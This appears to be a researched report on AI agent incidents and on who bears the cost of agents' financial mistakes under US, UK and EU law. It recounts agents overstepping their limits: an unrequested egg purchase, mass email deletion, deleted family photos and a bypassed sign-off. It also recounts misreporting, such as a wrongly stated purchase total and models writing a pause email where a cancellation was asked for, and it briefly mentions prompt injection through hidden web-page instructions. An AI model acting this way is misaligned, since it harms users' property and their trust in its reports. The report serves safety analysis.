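The researchers searched two public databases of published reports about AI systems that caused harm or controversy, the AIAAIC repository (2,249 entries) and the AI Incident Database (1,505 entries). They selected entries that involved one of 98 agent products, carried an "agentic" tag or had "agent" or "bot" in the title, which gave 950 candidates after duplicates were removed. They then checked the news reports behind each candidate and dropped 255. In about half of those, the system wasn't an agent. The others described no actual failure, or one that didn't arise between an agent and the people using or encountering it. Their definition of an agent is broad enough to include chatbots, Alexa and Tesla's Autopilot.

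A check of 280 of the 2,775 entries that the search left out found 23 that belonged in the collection. At that rate, the search missed about 230 relevant incidents, so the 695 collected are roughly three-quarters of the relevant incidents in the two databases. All 23 fit the existing categories.

The researchers then coded 453 incidents as low autonomy and 242 as high autonomy. At low autonomy, a person is involved in each action the system takes. At high autonomy, the agent takes the lead, and the person only assigns the task, approves what the agent proposes or sees the result. High autonomy therefore includes both agents that stop for approval and agents that never ask for it.

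Two of the researchers coded 139 incidents separately to check whether they agreed. Their Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.95 for autonomy and between 0.80 and 0.89 for the four types of failure below. The full taxonomy has twelve types, and an incident can count under more than one.

| Type of failure | What goes wrong | Incidents | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
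|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary violation | The agent does more, or reaches further, than the user asked in the current task | 261 | 170 | 91 |
| Undetected failure | Nobody notices an error before it affects later actions or other people | 152 | 114 | 38 |
| Dependency | A person comes to rely on the agent for emotional support, judgement or tasks they used to manage | 54 | 49 | 5 |
| Overextension of delegated authority | A permission given for one purpose gradually extends to other activities | 44 | 16 | 28 |

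These counts include only reported cases, so they don't show how often agents fail. Severe incidents and those covered in English are probably over-represented, and unnoticed failures rarely appear. Most high-autonomy incidents are recent, so some of the differences between the last two columns may be differences between older and newer products.

### One overreach or a spreading permission

A boundary violation happens within a single task, so comparing the request with the result reveals it. Finding an overextended permission requires comparing what the agent can do now with what the user agreed to, perhaps a year earlier.

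The records contain about six boundary violations for every overextended permission. This ratio is weak evidence of which is more common at home, because overextended permissions are harder to notice. A customer whose assistant buys the wrong thing has a receipt and a reason to complain, but a family may not notice that an assistant can still read its email months after the task ended.

The overextension cases in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* also differ from household creep, since none involves a family that gave an assistant slightly more access each month. In December 2025, for instance, Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access all at once while fixing a bug. It bypassed the two-person sign-off for such changes and took a cloud service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours. Other cases concern data, such as the recordings behind Apple's Siri settlement.

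A case from North Carolina comes closer. Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026) describes how Chris Boyd, a software engineer who was snowed in, set up an open-source agent called OpenClaw to send him a news digest at 5:30 every morning. He then gave it access to iMessage, and it sent more than 500 messages to him and his wife and spammed other contacts. Boyd had widened the agent's access himself, but he never asked it to send those messages. However, this happened within about a week, and the problem was easy to notice.

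Most of the dependency cases concern emotional attachment to chatbots, which has little to do with running a household, but one of the five high-autonomy cases resembles automation complacency. A Tesla driver who had used Autopilot for months and posted videos praising it died in 2016 when his car drove under a lorry. Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the trip, and his hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time.

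### Operator and the eggs

In early 2025 Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist, tried Operator, an early OpenAI agent that controlled its own web browser. As he recounts in The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (2025), he asked it to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered". To search, Operator needed his logins for grocery delivery services, and he didn't think about the credit cards saved in those accounts.

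Operator found eggs for $5.99 on one site, but that site had a $20 minimum order, so it moved on to Instacart. Fowler could have watched its browser, but he had walked away from his computer. A few minutes later, his credit card app notified him of a purchase. Operator had ordered a dozen eggs for $13.19, plus $18.24 in fees and a tip, for a total of $31.43. It reported the purchase only afterwards and gave the total as $19.68. Fowler found out too late to stop the order, and the eggs arrived.

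Fowler wanted only advice, but the logins also let Operator buy groceries. Grocery accounts don't normally have a read-only login, so an agent that can see delivery prices can usually check out too. This was a single overreach, because Fowler had never let Operator buy groceries before and it went wrong on the first attempt.

OpenAI had designed Operator to ask for confirmation before any purchase. The company told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake, and that it was examining why the agent "occasionally doesn't send confirmations". With ChatGPT Wallet, the card network issues the payment details only after the user approves, so an agent that failed to ask would have no payment details to use. That protection doesn't cover a card the user has already saved with a shop.

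The same arrangement had worked better on Fowler's internet bill, where Operator gave him the advice he wanted and bought nothing. It first misread a plan that would cut the bill by $13 as one costing $13, but when he asked for the full price, it found in the small print that the price would rise by $16 after an introductory period.

### OpenClaw and the emails

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs AI alignment research at Meta, connected the AI tool OpenClaw to her personal inbox. Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend, so she knew more than most users about what could go wrong. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, she asked it to "check this inbox too and suggest what you would archive or delete", and not to act until she told it to.

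OpenClaw ran on a Mac mini, and Yue sent it instructions from her phone. Landymore, in *Meta's Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake*, describes screenshots in which the agent said it would trash everything older than February 15 that wasn't on a list to keep. Yue told it to stop three times, but it carried on until she ran to the computer and shut it down. Unlike Fowler, she could see what was happening, but she could not stop it from her phone. Readers later told her that OpenClaw has a built-in command, the single word "stop", but each of her messages had included other words.

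Yue's inbox filled the model's context window, which is the limited amount of text it can take in at once. When the window fills up, OpenClaw compresses the earlier material and loses some of the detail. In this case, it lost her instruction not to act but kept the task of clearing the inbox.

Accounts differ on how much she lost. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* reports that the agent irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails. But OpenClaw's message to her said it had "bulk-trashed and archived" hundreds, and Gmail normally keeps trashed emails for 30 days. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) mentions only an attempt to delete them.

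Yue called it a "rookie mistake". She had used the same method for weeks on a small test inbox, and its success there had made her overconfident. Her test did not meet Lijo's rule that clean checks must come from the same kind of task, because the small inbox never filled the context window. She chose to give the agent her real inbox but relied on a safeguard she had tested only where little was at stake, so the incident is a rapid case of convenience creep as well as an overreach.

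Yue was running open-source software on her own computer, so nobody had clearly failed her as OpenAI had failed Fowler. Speaking in Barcelona the following month, the researcher Kate Crawford used the incident to ask how anyone could build accountability into agents that book flights and medical appointments. Ahmed (2026) reports in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* that Crawford accused technology companies of avoiding responsibility by blaming the algorithm.

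### Claude Cowork and the family photographs

Also in February 2026, the investor Nick Davidov asked Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, to organise his wife's desktop. According to dev.ua's *A man asked Claude Cowork to tidy up his wife's files*, Cowork asked to delete what it had identified as temporary Microsoft Office files, and he agreed. It then deleted a folder of photographs his wife had taken over 15 years, including pictures of their children and friends' weddings.

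Davidov had approved one deletion, but a different one removed the photographs. Landymore's *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to "Organize" Wife's PC* includes a screenshot in which Claude explained that its script had run a delete command on a folder it had wrongly taken to be empty. Davidov could not have anticipated that command, and he learned about it because Claude told him.

The command had bypassed the computer's Trash. NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack* reports that Apple's Time Machine backup and ordinary recovery tools failed. The files survived only because iCloud, Apple's online storage, keeps deleted files for 30 days. Davidov learned this when he phoned Apple.

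The photographs belonged to his wife, who hadn't given the agent any instructions. She forgave him before he had worked out how to recover them.

### Why an approval step can fail

Fowler, Yue and Davidov all had some kind of approval step. Operator didn't use the one OpenAI had designed, OpenClaw lost the one Yue had typed, and Davidov answered a question about different files. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* adds two more ways approval can fail. An agent can inherit the authority of the person who was supposed to approve, as Kiro did, or people can approve without really checking, as many of Anthropic's testers did.

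Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether setting rules in advance could keep people from approving actions out of fatigue. The 113 participants, who had no professional software background, supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused each action, and another left the reviewing to an AI model. A third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something and accessing private information.

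The group that set rules blocked the least overreach, about 20 percentage points less than the group that approved every action and 14.5 points less than the AI reviewer. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", so they still had to make most of the decisions during the day. They let through 148 of the 245 actions that nobody had requested, or about 60%, approving 133 themselves and allowing 15 to run automatically under "allow" rules. The 20-point difference suggests that people who approved every action still let through about 40%.

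Choosing "ask" was understandable because spending, sending and deleting each included something the user needed, which "never" would have blocked. Private information was the only category where "never" would have blocked nothing the user needed, and participants couldn't have known this beforehand. Yan compared three complete designs, so the experiment can't show why the rules did worse. Perhaps people who had already set a rule felt they had dealt with the risk. The rules reduced the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but they didn't reliably save time once Yan included the time spent setting them.

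People may also approve a document that looks like the one they asked for but does something else. In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) asked 360 Americans to manage an imaginary $10,000 investment. Each used an AI assistant to write a letter supporting the investment, then withdrew from it and asked for a cancellation letter. For 60 participants, the assistant wrote a letter that only suspended the investment, in line with their earlier enthusiasm. Although the whole letter was on the screen, 45 of the 60 sent it.

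Of those 45, 34 said afterwards that they wanted a suspension, so most may not have minded. Even among people who got the correct letter, 43% ended up preferring a suspension. But the other 11 of the 45 said they still wanted to cancel, even though they had sent a suspension letter. Participants didn't rate this assistant as any pushier than one that did what they asked.

Yang scripted the assistant's replies, so the experiment shows how people react to such a letter but doesn't measure how often an assistant would write one. A separate test used six real models, which have since been superseded. Each model spent ten turns helping a simulated founder think through a stock market listing. The founder then decided against listing and asked for an email telling the board. The models wrote that email in 9 of 90 runs. In 36 runs they wrote one announcing a pause or delay instead, and in 45 they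 withheld the email.

Here an earlier conversation interfered with a later choice, though the assistant's permissions had not expanded. Such interference could still make a delegation harder to take back. Someone who had praised a streaming service for months might ask an assistant to cancel it, approve the assistant's message without reading it closely, and find that the subscription was only paused.

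### Between full delegation and shutdown

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* argues that users can hand over authority or switch an agent off, but have few options in between. The researchers want people to be able to limit an agent before it starts, stop it partway through and reverse what it has done. In the incidents they studied, people who regained control generally did so from outside the conversation. Yue had to reach her computer, and the police in Pinneberg unplugged the Echo. The researchers also consider limits typed into the conversation weak, because the agent treats them as requests to weigh against its other instructions.

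Incident records probably make controls look less effective than they are, because they leave out the times a limit worked. If a bank declines an agent's payment, nobody adds it to a database. Some household products already have intermediate controls, such as Amazon's Auto Buy, which covers one product at one price for up to six months.

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this more systematically in *Overeager Coding Agents*, though only with programming tools. They gave four coding agents harmless jobs and counted the runs in which an agent went outside the request and either changed something or read sensitive data. In one scenario, the job was to tidy a folder that held two junk files and the only copy of some important login details. Three of the four agents deleted the login details.

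Across 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs, three products that let the agent continue without asking overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the product and the model. The fourth, OpenHands, asks before continuing and overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5%. When the products all used Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate still ranged from 1.1% to 27.7%. This supports the Carnegie Mellon researchers' view that the way a company sets up an agent matters as well as the model. But the tests were automated, so they don't show how well OpenHands would work with a tired user who keeps answering yes.

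Qu and colleagues also found that written limits can work. In a set of paired scenarios, Claude Code never overstepped when the request stated what it was allowed to touch, but it overstepped in 17.1% of them without that text. Yue's experience suggests that a written limit is much less reliable on a long job, where the agent may lose the instruction partway through.

### Expiry dates, spending limits and undo

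An expiry date suits permissions that people forget. Suppose a household gives an assistant ten new permissions a year and needs each for only a week. After three years, 30 are active if none expires, but usually no more than one is if each lasts 30 days. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* identifies permissions that outlive their purpose as a problem but doesn't test expiry as a remedy. The best indirect evidence is Einav and colleagues' finding that many subscriptions ended when a payment card needed replacing.

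Permission expiry would not have helped Fowler, Yue or Davidov, because each agent went wrong while doing a job its user had just given it. Expiry also creates more renewal requests, which people may approve without reading. A sensible compromise would be to let unused permissions lapse and keep those the household uses every week.

A spending limit could have stopped the egg purchase, but only if something other than Operator enforced it. Operator would have allowed the purchase under a $20 limit because it put the total at $19.68, although the real charge was $31.43. A $20 limit enforced by a card company, or a prepaid balance of $20, would have blocked the charge. Fowler had asked only for information, however, so the right limit for his request was zero. The poor results in Yan's study aren't evidence against spending limits, because participants could set a general rule for spending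 but couldn't specify an amount.

Making actions reversible would have helped most in the incidents involving emails and photographs. An agent tidying a desktop needs permission to move files to the Trash, but not to empty it. The Carnegie Mellon researchers point out that a company has to build in reversibility beforehand, because an undo button can't restore what the agent has already destroyed. Some actions also affect people outside the household. In one incident, an agent exploring a gym's booking system removed another member from a waiting list and couldn't put them back.

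Deleted files can be recovered only if someone notices the loss in time. Davidov had 30 days to recover the photographs, and he knew about the loss straight away because the agent told him. If it hadn't, and his wife had next opened the folder at Christmas, iCloud would no longer have had them. A backup that lasts longer is safer, provided the agent can't reach it. In April 2026 a coding agent used by the company PocketOS deleted the company's main database and all the backups stored alongside it in about nine seconds. For family photographs, an external drive that somebody unplugs after each backup would be enough.

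## AI agents in American bank accounts and who pays for their mistakes

The AI agent Operator bought eggs that Geoffrey Fowler did not want, which cost him $31.43. An agent that can log in to a bank account could lose much more of its user's money, and in October 2026 several of the largest American banks moved to keep such agents out.

On October 22, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, for the news site Axios, that major banks were detecting outside AI agents inside customers' accounts. Usually a customer had given the agent their username and password. Although the customers had agreed to this access, the banks called it unauthorised because most of them require customers to log in themselves. Some agents had contacted call centres or appeared to act independently of their users' instructions. One bank executive said it was hard to tell agents apart or to know whether a customer had let a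 particular agent in.

Almost all of this comes from people Mills doesn't name, and the article gives no figures for agents, customers or dollars lost. The claim about independent agents is the weakest part, because Mills's sources also said that many banks can't tell whether a customer directed an agent's activity. If so, those banks can't be sure that the agent acted on its own. For example, when an agent contacts a call centre about a $35 fee, the bank doesn't know whether the customer asked it to get the fee back.

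The claim about passwords is easier to believe. In CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, published the next day, Mills said that "a lot of cases" would simply be customers giving their login to an agent the bank hadn't vetted. TechRadar's opinion column *AI agents are going rogue inside bank accounts* took an alarmed tone about the story but acknowledged that there was no confirmed epidemic of assistants emptying savings accounts.

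### How the banks responded

Some banks had announced restrictions before the Axios report, and Albu (2026) summarised them on October 19 in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*. Citi does not let outside agents log in to customer accounts or make transactions on its platforms. JPMorgan Chase said it would also block them until it had built its own tools to protect customers, citing a risk of "rogue agents" that could number in the thousands.

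Bank of America said it was limiting agents' access to deposits while it worked out who is liable for a payment that an AI authorises. It also wants a person to approve any money leaving an account. A household that makes a few large transfers a month might read these approval requests more carefully than Anthropic's testers read their dozens of prompts.

Morgan Stanley's position is less clear. Mills's sources said the bank had begun blocking outside agents, while its spokesperson said it had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms". Both could be true, because a bank can block agents as a precaution. The statement also doesn't rule out that the bank had seen agents that customers had given access, since few people would call those rogue.

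A Chase spokesperson told Mills that customers should not give their usernames and passwords to anyone. That is good advice, but a customer who wants an agent to pay the bills may have no other way to give the agent access.

### Sharing a password or granting limited access

An agent with a customer's password can do almost anything the customer can do online, including sending money and changing the contact details, even if the customer only wanted a summary of last month's spending.

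Banks have dealt for years with companies that log in as their customers. American Banker's *Wells Fargo, PNC tell Trustly to stop screen scraping customer data* explains how companies that collect financial data used to show people a page that looked like their bank's, ask for their login, and then use it to copy their data. Banks complained that this "screen scraping" blocked their servers and interfered with fraud detection. An AI agent with a password raises the same problems, and it can also send money. If it logs in at strange hours from a distant data centre, the bank may stop treating such logins as suspicious, which would help a thief.

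A data connection avoids sharing the password. The details vary between banks, but it typically works like this:

1. The app sends the customer to the bank's own website, where they sign in.
2. The customer chooses which accounts and information to share.
3. The bank gives the app a digital key, called an access token, that covers only those accounts and that information.
4. The app presents the key whenever it wants data, and the bank refuses any request the key doesn't cover.
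5. The customer can cancel the key without changing their password.

Wells Fargo's *Connect Account Information Terms and Conditions* describes such a service, in which the customer authorises the bank to share information with another company and can later end the arrangement.

With a data connection, the bank enforces the limit on what an agent can do. Summer Yue instead relied on a typed instruction not to act, which her agent lost. If an agent with a read-only key lost its instructions and tried to send $900, the bank would reject the request.

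Most banks have allowed AI agents read-only access or are moving towards it, according to Mills, and they already grant it to budgeting apps such as Quicken. Read-only access spares banks most disputes over missing money, because the agent can't move any. Customers still give up some privacy, since a list of transactions can show that they saw a therapist, used a pawnbroker or made a political donation.

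A data connection can also allow payments. A bank could issue a key that lets an agent pay the landlord, the electricity company and the water company, up to $1,500 a month in total. For many households, that would be more useful than read-only access and far safer than a shared password. While banks offer no such key, customers who want an agent to pay their bills must either keep paying by hand or direct debit, or break the bank's rules by sharing their password, as some keen customers will.

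Federal rules could eventually make these connections more common. Congress told the CFPB, the consumer finance regulator that fined Digit, to write rules letting people share their financial data with companies they choose. The CFPB was still revising them in early 2026. *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for retail banks, points out that the law behind these rules doesn't settle who is liable when an agent makes a mistake.

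### What banks gain by keeping agents out

Many Americans leave money in checking accounts, which pay 0.1% on average. Albu cites a report in which the chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm, warned that AI assistants could automatically move this cash into accounts paying 3.3% to 5%. A household that moved $5,000 would earn $165 to $250 a year instead of $5.

Banks would lose what those households gained. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. The Apollo report estimated that paying 3% on them would cost $47 billion a year, close to half of the three banks' combined annual earnings. American lenders have told regulators about the risk of losing deposits, which suggests that rogue agents are not their only concern.

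Customers can already move the money themselves, usually in a few minutes, but most don't get round to it. Banks, like companies that sell subscriptions, earn a lot from this inattention. An agent that checked interest rates every month would end it, so the household would gain from delegating.

The security concern can still be genuine, because an agent that moves cash too readily could overdraw an account, as Digit's algorithm did. The Apollo economist also argued that banks use cheap deposits to fund lending, so a large outflow could affect borrowers too. A customer with a read-only assistant can still learn about a better account and move the money by hand.

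The banks' own assistants deserve more suspicion. Colliander (2026) notes in *Bankerna* that several large American banks tightened their terms for outside agents while building their own assistants. A bank's assistant would probably be safer to give account access than an unvetted one, but the bank has little reason to let it recommend a rival's savings account. Banks could answer this criticism by letting vetted outside agents move money, with approval, between accounts in the customer's own name.

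Banks can also earn income from fees for data connections. In September 2025, Plaid, the company that links bank accounts to ChatGPT, agreed to pay JPMorgan for data on the bank's customers. American Banker reported that Wells Fargo and PNC were not yet charging, though PNC's chief executive said the bank was in discussions.

### Regulation E

The main American protection against losing money from a bank account is the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978. Regulation E, the set of rules that puts it into effect, limits what a customer can lose to an "unauthorised" transfer. Bankers Compliance's *Electronic Fund Transfers* reproduces the definition, which has three conditions:

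- a person other than the customer initiated the transfer;
- that person did so "without actual authority";
- the customer received no benefit from it.

The banks in the Axios report objected to agents that they themselves had not authorised, but under Regulation E "unauthorised" means not authorised by the customer.

The definition of an unauthorised transfer excludes transfers by anyone the customer "furnished" with an "access device", unless the customer has told the bank that transfers by that person are no longer authorised. The CFPB defines an access device as a card, a code or any "other means of access" that a customer can use to start a transfer. The examples in its *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions* include PINs and telephone transfer codes, so an online banking login almost certainly counts.

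The exception makes sense for people. Suppose a man lends his brother a debit card and PIN to take out $40, and the brother takes out $400. Under Regulation E, the man bears the loss even though his brother exceeded the agreed limit. The bank had no way of knowing about that limit, while the man chose to trust his brother and is better placed to get the money back.

An agent's user could be in the same position. The exception, if it applies, depends on whether the customer shared the login, not on why. Someone who shares a password so that an agent can look for forgotten subscriptions would take on the risk of a mistaken transfer immediately, but may not think about that risk until months later, when they first ask the agent to pay something. The law is therefore a poor match for convenience creep, in which each step seems to give the agent only a little more authority.

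When a transfer is unauthorised, the most a customer can lose depends on how quickly they report it:

- $50, if they tell the bank within two business days of learning that someone has stolen their access device.
- $500, if they tell it later than that.
- No limit on transfers that take place more than 60 days after the bank sent a statement showing the first one, if an earlier report would have prevented them.

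The bank also has to prove that the customer authorised a disputed transfer. This gives a customer who never shared their login a strong starting position, but the outcome for one who did may depend on whether the exception applies.

### A $900 payment to the wrong person

Suppose a tenant gives an agent her bank login and asks it to pay her $900 rent. The agent looks through her saved payees and picks a former flatmate with the same surname as her landlord. She notices the mistake the next morning. The table compares her likely loss with the outcomes of some similar cases.

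| How the $900 was lost | Would it count as unauthorised? | Her likely loss |
|---|---|---|
| Her agent used her login and picked the wrong payee | Probably not, because she gave it the login | $900, unless the flatmate returns it |
| Her agent did this after she had told the bank to stop accepting its transfers | Probably | Nothing |
| A thief used her stolen password | Yes | $50 at most, if she reports it promptly |
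| Her agent bought the wrong thing with her credit card | Probably not, if she had let it use the card for shopping | Up to $900, less any refund |

If an AI agent pays a user's flatmate by mistake, the user can ask her bank to request the money back. The flatmate usually has no right to keep it, but if he has spent it, she may have to take him to court over an amount hardly worth the trouble.

If a well-known AI assistant misreads a surname and sends $900 to the wrong person, the customer could lose the full amount. She would normally lose only $50 if a thief made the same transfer using login details stolen in a data breach, which the CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* confirm is unauthorised. The $50 limit would normally apply even if she took a week to report the theft, because the higher limit is for further transfers that a prompt report would have prevented.

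Credit cards fall under a separate rule, Regulation Z, which limits the cardholder's loss from unauthorised use to $50. The card networks voluntarily reduce that to zero. But a charge is not unauthorised if whoever used the card had "actual, implied, or apparent authority", and the Consumer Bankers Association considers it unclear, at best, how this applies to agents. If the tenant had asked her agent to buy a $500 laptop and it bought one for $900, the shop and the card company could both reasonably argue that the agent had authority to use the card.

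She would still be better off than with the bank transfer, mainly because she bought something from a shop. She could return the laptop, or dispute the charge if it never arrived. The money would also stay in her bank account during the dispute. ChatGPT Wallet keeps these dispute rights, but because the user must approve each card purchase, it is harder to claim that she didn't authorise the payment.

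Promises of "zero liability" don't settle who pays for an AI agent's mistakes. Wells Fargo offers this protection on its debit and credit cards, but only for unauthorised transactions that the customer reports promptly, so it still depends on whether the agent's transaction counts as unauthorised.

Telling the bank to stop accepting the agent's transfers is the most useful protection Regulation E gives the tenant, and it is free. She should also change her password so the agent can't log in. If it gets in anyway, her notice moves the legal risk to the bank. Neither step would recover the $900 she has already lost.

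### Whether software counts as a person

Regulation E refers to transfers by a "person", which it defines as a human being or an organisation, such as a corporation. Software is neither, which might seem to help the tenant because she gave her login to an agent, not a person.

But if no other person is involved, the transfer doesn't meet the definition of unauthorised, because the agent is only a tool, like a web browser, and the tenant made the payment herself. If the company that runs the agent counts as that other person, the exception applies because she gave the company her login, so she loses $900 in either case.

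She could argue that the company is a person, that it had no authority to pay the flatmate, and that typing a password into an app isn't the same as furnishing it to the company. A sympathetic court might accept this argument, but it stretches the ordinary meaning of the words.

The question matters more once she has told the bank to stop the agent's transfers. If the company counts as a person under the rule, she has withdrawn its authority and the bank bears the loss from any later transfer. If the agent is only her tool, the bank could reply that there was no one whose authority she could withdraw. That would be harsh on someone who did exactly what the rule requires, so a court would probably try to avoid that result.

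Other American law leans towards treating software as a tool. Most states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, drafted in 1999, which recognises that "electronic agents" (computer programs or other automated means) can form a contract even if nobody reviewed what they did. The act covers whether a contract exists, but it doesn't decide who pays for a mistaken transfer.

Deciding who pays is even harder when someone attacks the agent. If a thief steals the tenant's password from the AI company's servers and uses it to transfer money, the transfer is unauthorised because she never gave him access. But an attacker might hide instructions on a web page that the agent reads and trick it into sending the $900, in which case the transfer comes from an agent she had given access. The bank could treat this as a mistake by her chosen agent, while she could argue that the attacker initiated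 the transfer and had no authority. The Consumer Bankers Association lists compromised agents among the unanswered questions, and lawyers quoted in Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect agents to test the limits of consumer protection law.

### The banks' new terms

Banks are setting their own rules for AI agents without waiting for the courts. In *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement*, Wells Fargo told customers that from November 24, 2026, it may treat requests made through an outside AI tool as if they came directly from the customer. It also reserved the right to block some of these tools. Customers who kept using online banking after that date accepted the terms automatically. A customer who connected an agent before the change and ignored the notice may not know that the terms are different.

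Citi went further and now treats everything an outside agent does as the customer's own act, even if someone has hacked the agent, according to the Korean journalist 송 (2026) in *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다*. PNC and Citizens have also changed their terms.

These terms add little to the customer's risk from an ordinary mistake, because Regulation E probably left the tenant with the $900 loss already. They could help by making the risk clear to people who read them. A clause about hacking is more doubtful, because the Electronic Fund Transfer Act does not allow a contract to waive the rights it gives customers. If a thief's transfer is unauthorised under the Act, Citi's terms can't make the customer pay for it.

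The clause could still save the bank money, because a customer may well give up when the bank rejects their claim and cites terms they accepted.

Regulators seem to have become more critical of the banks over the autumn. In October they privately welcomed the restrictions on agents, according to Albu, though officials thought the law might need clarifying. In December, PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported that regulators were examining the liability terms, and its *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported that California was considering whether major banks were shifting losses unfairly. These responses are compatible, since a regulator can support blocking unvetted agents and still object to making customers pay if one gains access.

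### Who else could pay

The company that runs an AI agent is an obvious candidate to pay for its mistakes, because it can do the most to prevent them. At present, it would be hard to make the company pay. At a 2025 meeting held by the Consumer Bankers Association with banks, technology companies, regulators and consumer advocates, participants doubted that many people would bring small claims against the providers of AI agents. Going to court is expensive, and most online services have terms that send disputes to private arbitration and prevent customers from suing as a group.

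Bankers have an interest in that conclusion because it draws attention away from what banks might owe. But the obstacles are real, and they leave the tenant in a weak position. Her bank can point to the login she shared, and the AI company can cite its terms of service.

An AI company could cover these losses cheaply if they are rare. As a hypothetical example, suppose an agent sends one payment in 10,000 to the wrong person, the average loss is $900, and a household makes ten payments a month. Losses would then average 90 cents per household per month, which the company could add to its subscription price without many customers noticing. Without such cover, most households would lose nothing in a given year, but about one in 80 would lose an average of $900. Families with little savings would benefit most from sharing the risk.

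This has some difficulties. Customers with full coverage might stop checking where their money goes, although many already check badly. Dishonest customers could blame the agent for payments they made themselves. Above all, the company would need to know its agent's error rate, or it could get far more claims than it wants to pay, as Digit did.

Making banks pay for agents' mistakes would protect customers most, because people already know how to complain to their bank. It would also give banks a strong reason to block every outside agent. If customers always paid, banks would have less reason to block agents, but customers may have no practical way to supervise a transfer that takes two seconds.

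Any fair system needs a record of what the customer asked for. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) describes a banking conference panel on how banks could verify this, since a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. In the tenant's case, a record of the instruction "pay $900 to the landlord" would show that the agent made the mistake. Without one, the bank sees only a correct password and a payee she had saved herself.

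The Consumer Bankers Association thinks immediate federal action is unlikely and suggests the industry could write private rules, as the card networks did. Those networks now give customers more protection than the law requires. They fund it by charging shops a fee, but an agent looking for the lowest price might choose a cheaper way to pay, such as a stablecoin (a digital currency designed to keep a steady value). The tenant could save $5 on a purchase and give up her right to dispute it without seeing the choice.

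### The British and European approach

British and EU payment laws predate AI agents, but they deal more directly than American law does with companies that act on a customer's behalf. The EU's second Payment Services Directive (2015) and Britain's Payment Services Regulations (2017) distinguish services that read account information from services that start payments. A company needs permission from a regulator to offer either, which in Britain is the Financial Conduct Authority. An AI company whose agent paid bills from customers' bank accounts would probably need that permission or have to work through a company that has it.

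If one of these services starts a payment that the customer didn't authorise, the bank has to refund the customer. It can then recover the money from the service if the service was responsible. The customer doesn't have to work out whose fault it was, which the American tenant would be unable to do.

British banks also had less freedom to block outside services. In 2017 the Competition and Markets Authority ordered the nine largest to build standard connections that let customers share their data and make payments through other companies. The order was meant to increase competition, so the authorities had already recognised that a bank may benefit from keeping its customers' data to itself.

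A customer who gives an agent their password has a weaker claim to reimbursement. British and EU law both require people to keep their login details safe. Losses from a stolen card or password are usually limited to £35 in Britain and €50 in the EU, but a customer who was grossly negligent can lose the whole amount. Sharing a password with an unvetted agent might count as gross negligence, though a court might decide that it doesn't because millions of sensible people do it.

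The tenant's mistake could also be expensive in Europe. A bank has generally done its job if it sends a payment to the account number on the instruction, even if that number belongs to the wrong person. It then only has to make reasonable efforts to get the money back. But banks in the euro area now have to compare the payee's name with the account before a transfer goes through, and most British banks do the same. This check would catch a landlord's name attached to a stranger's account number, but it would miss the tenant's mistake because her agent chose a real payee from her saved list, so the name and number would match.
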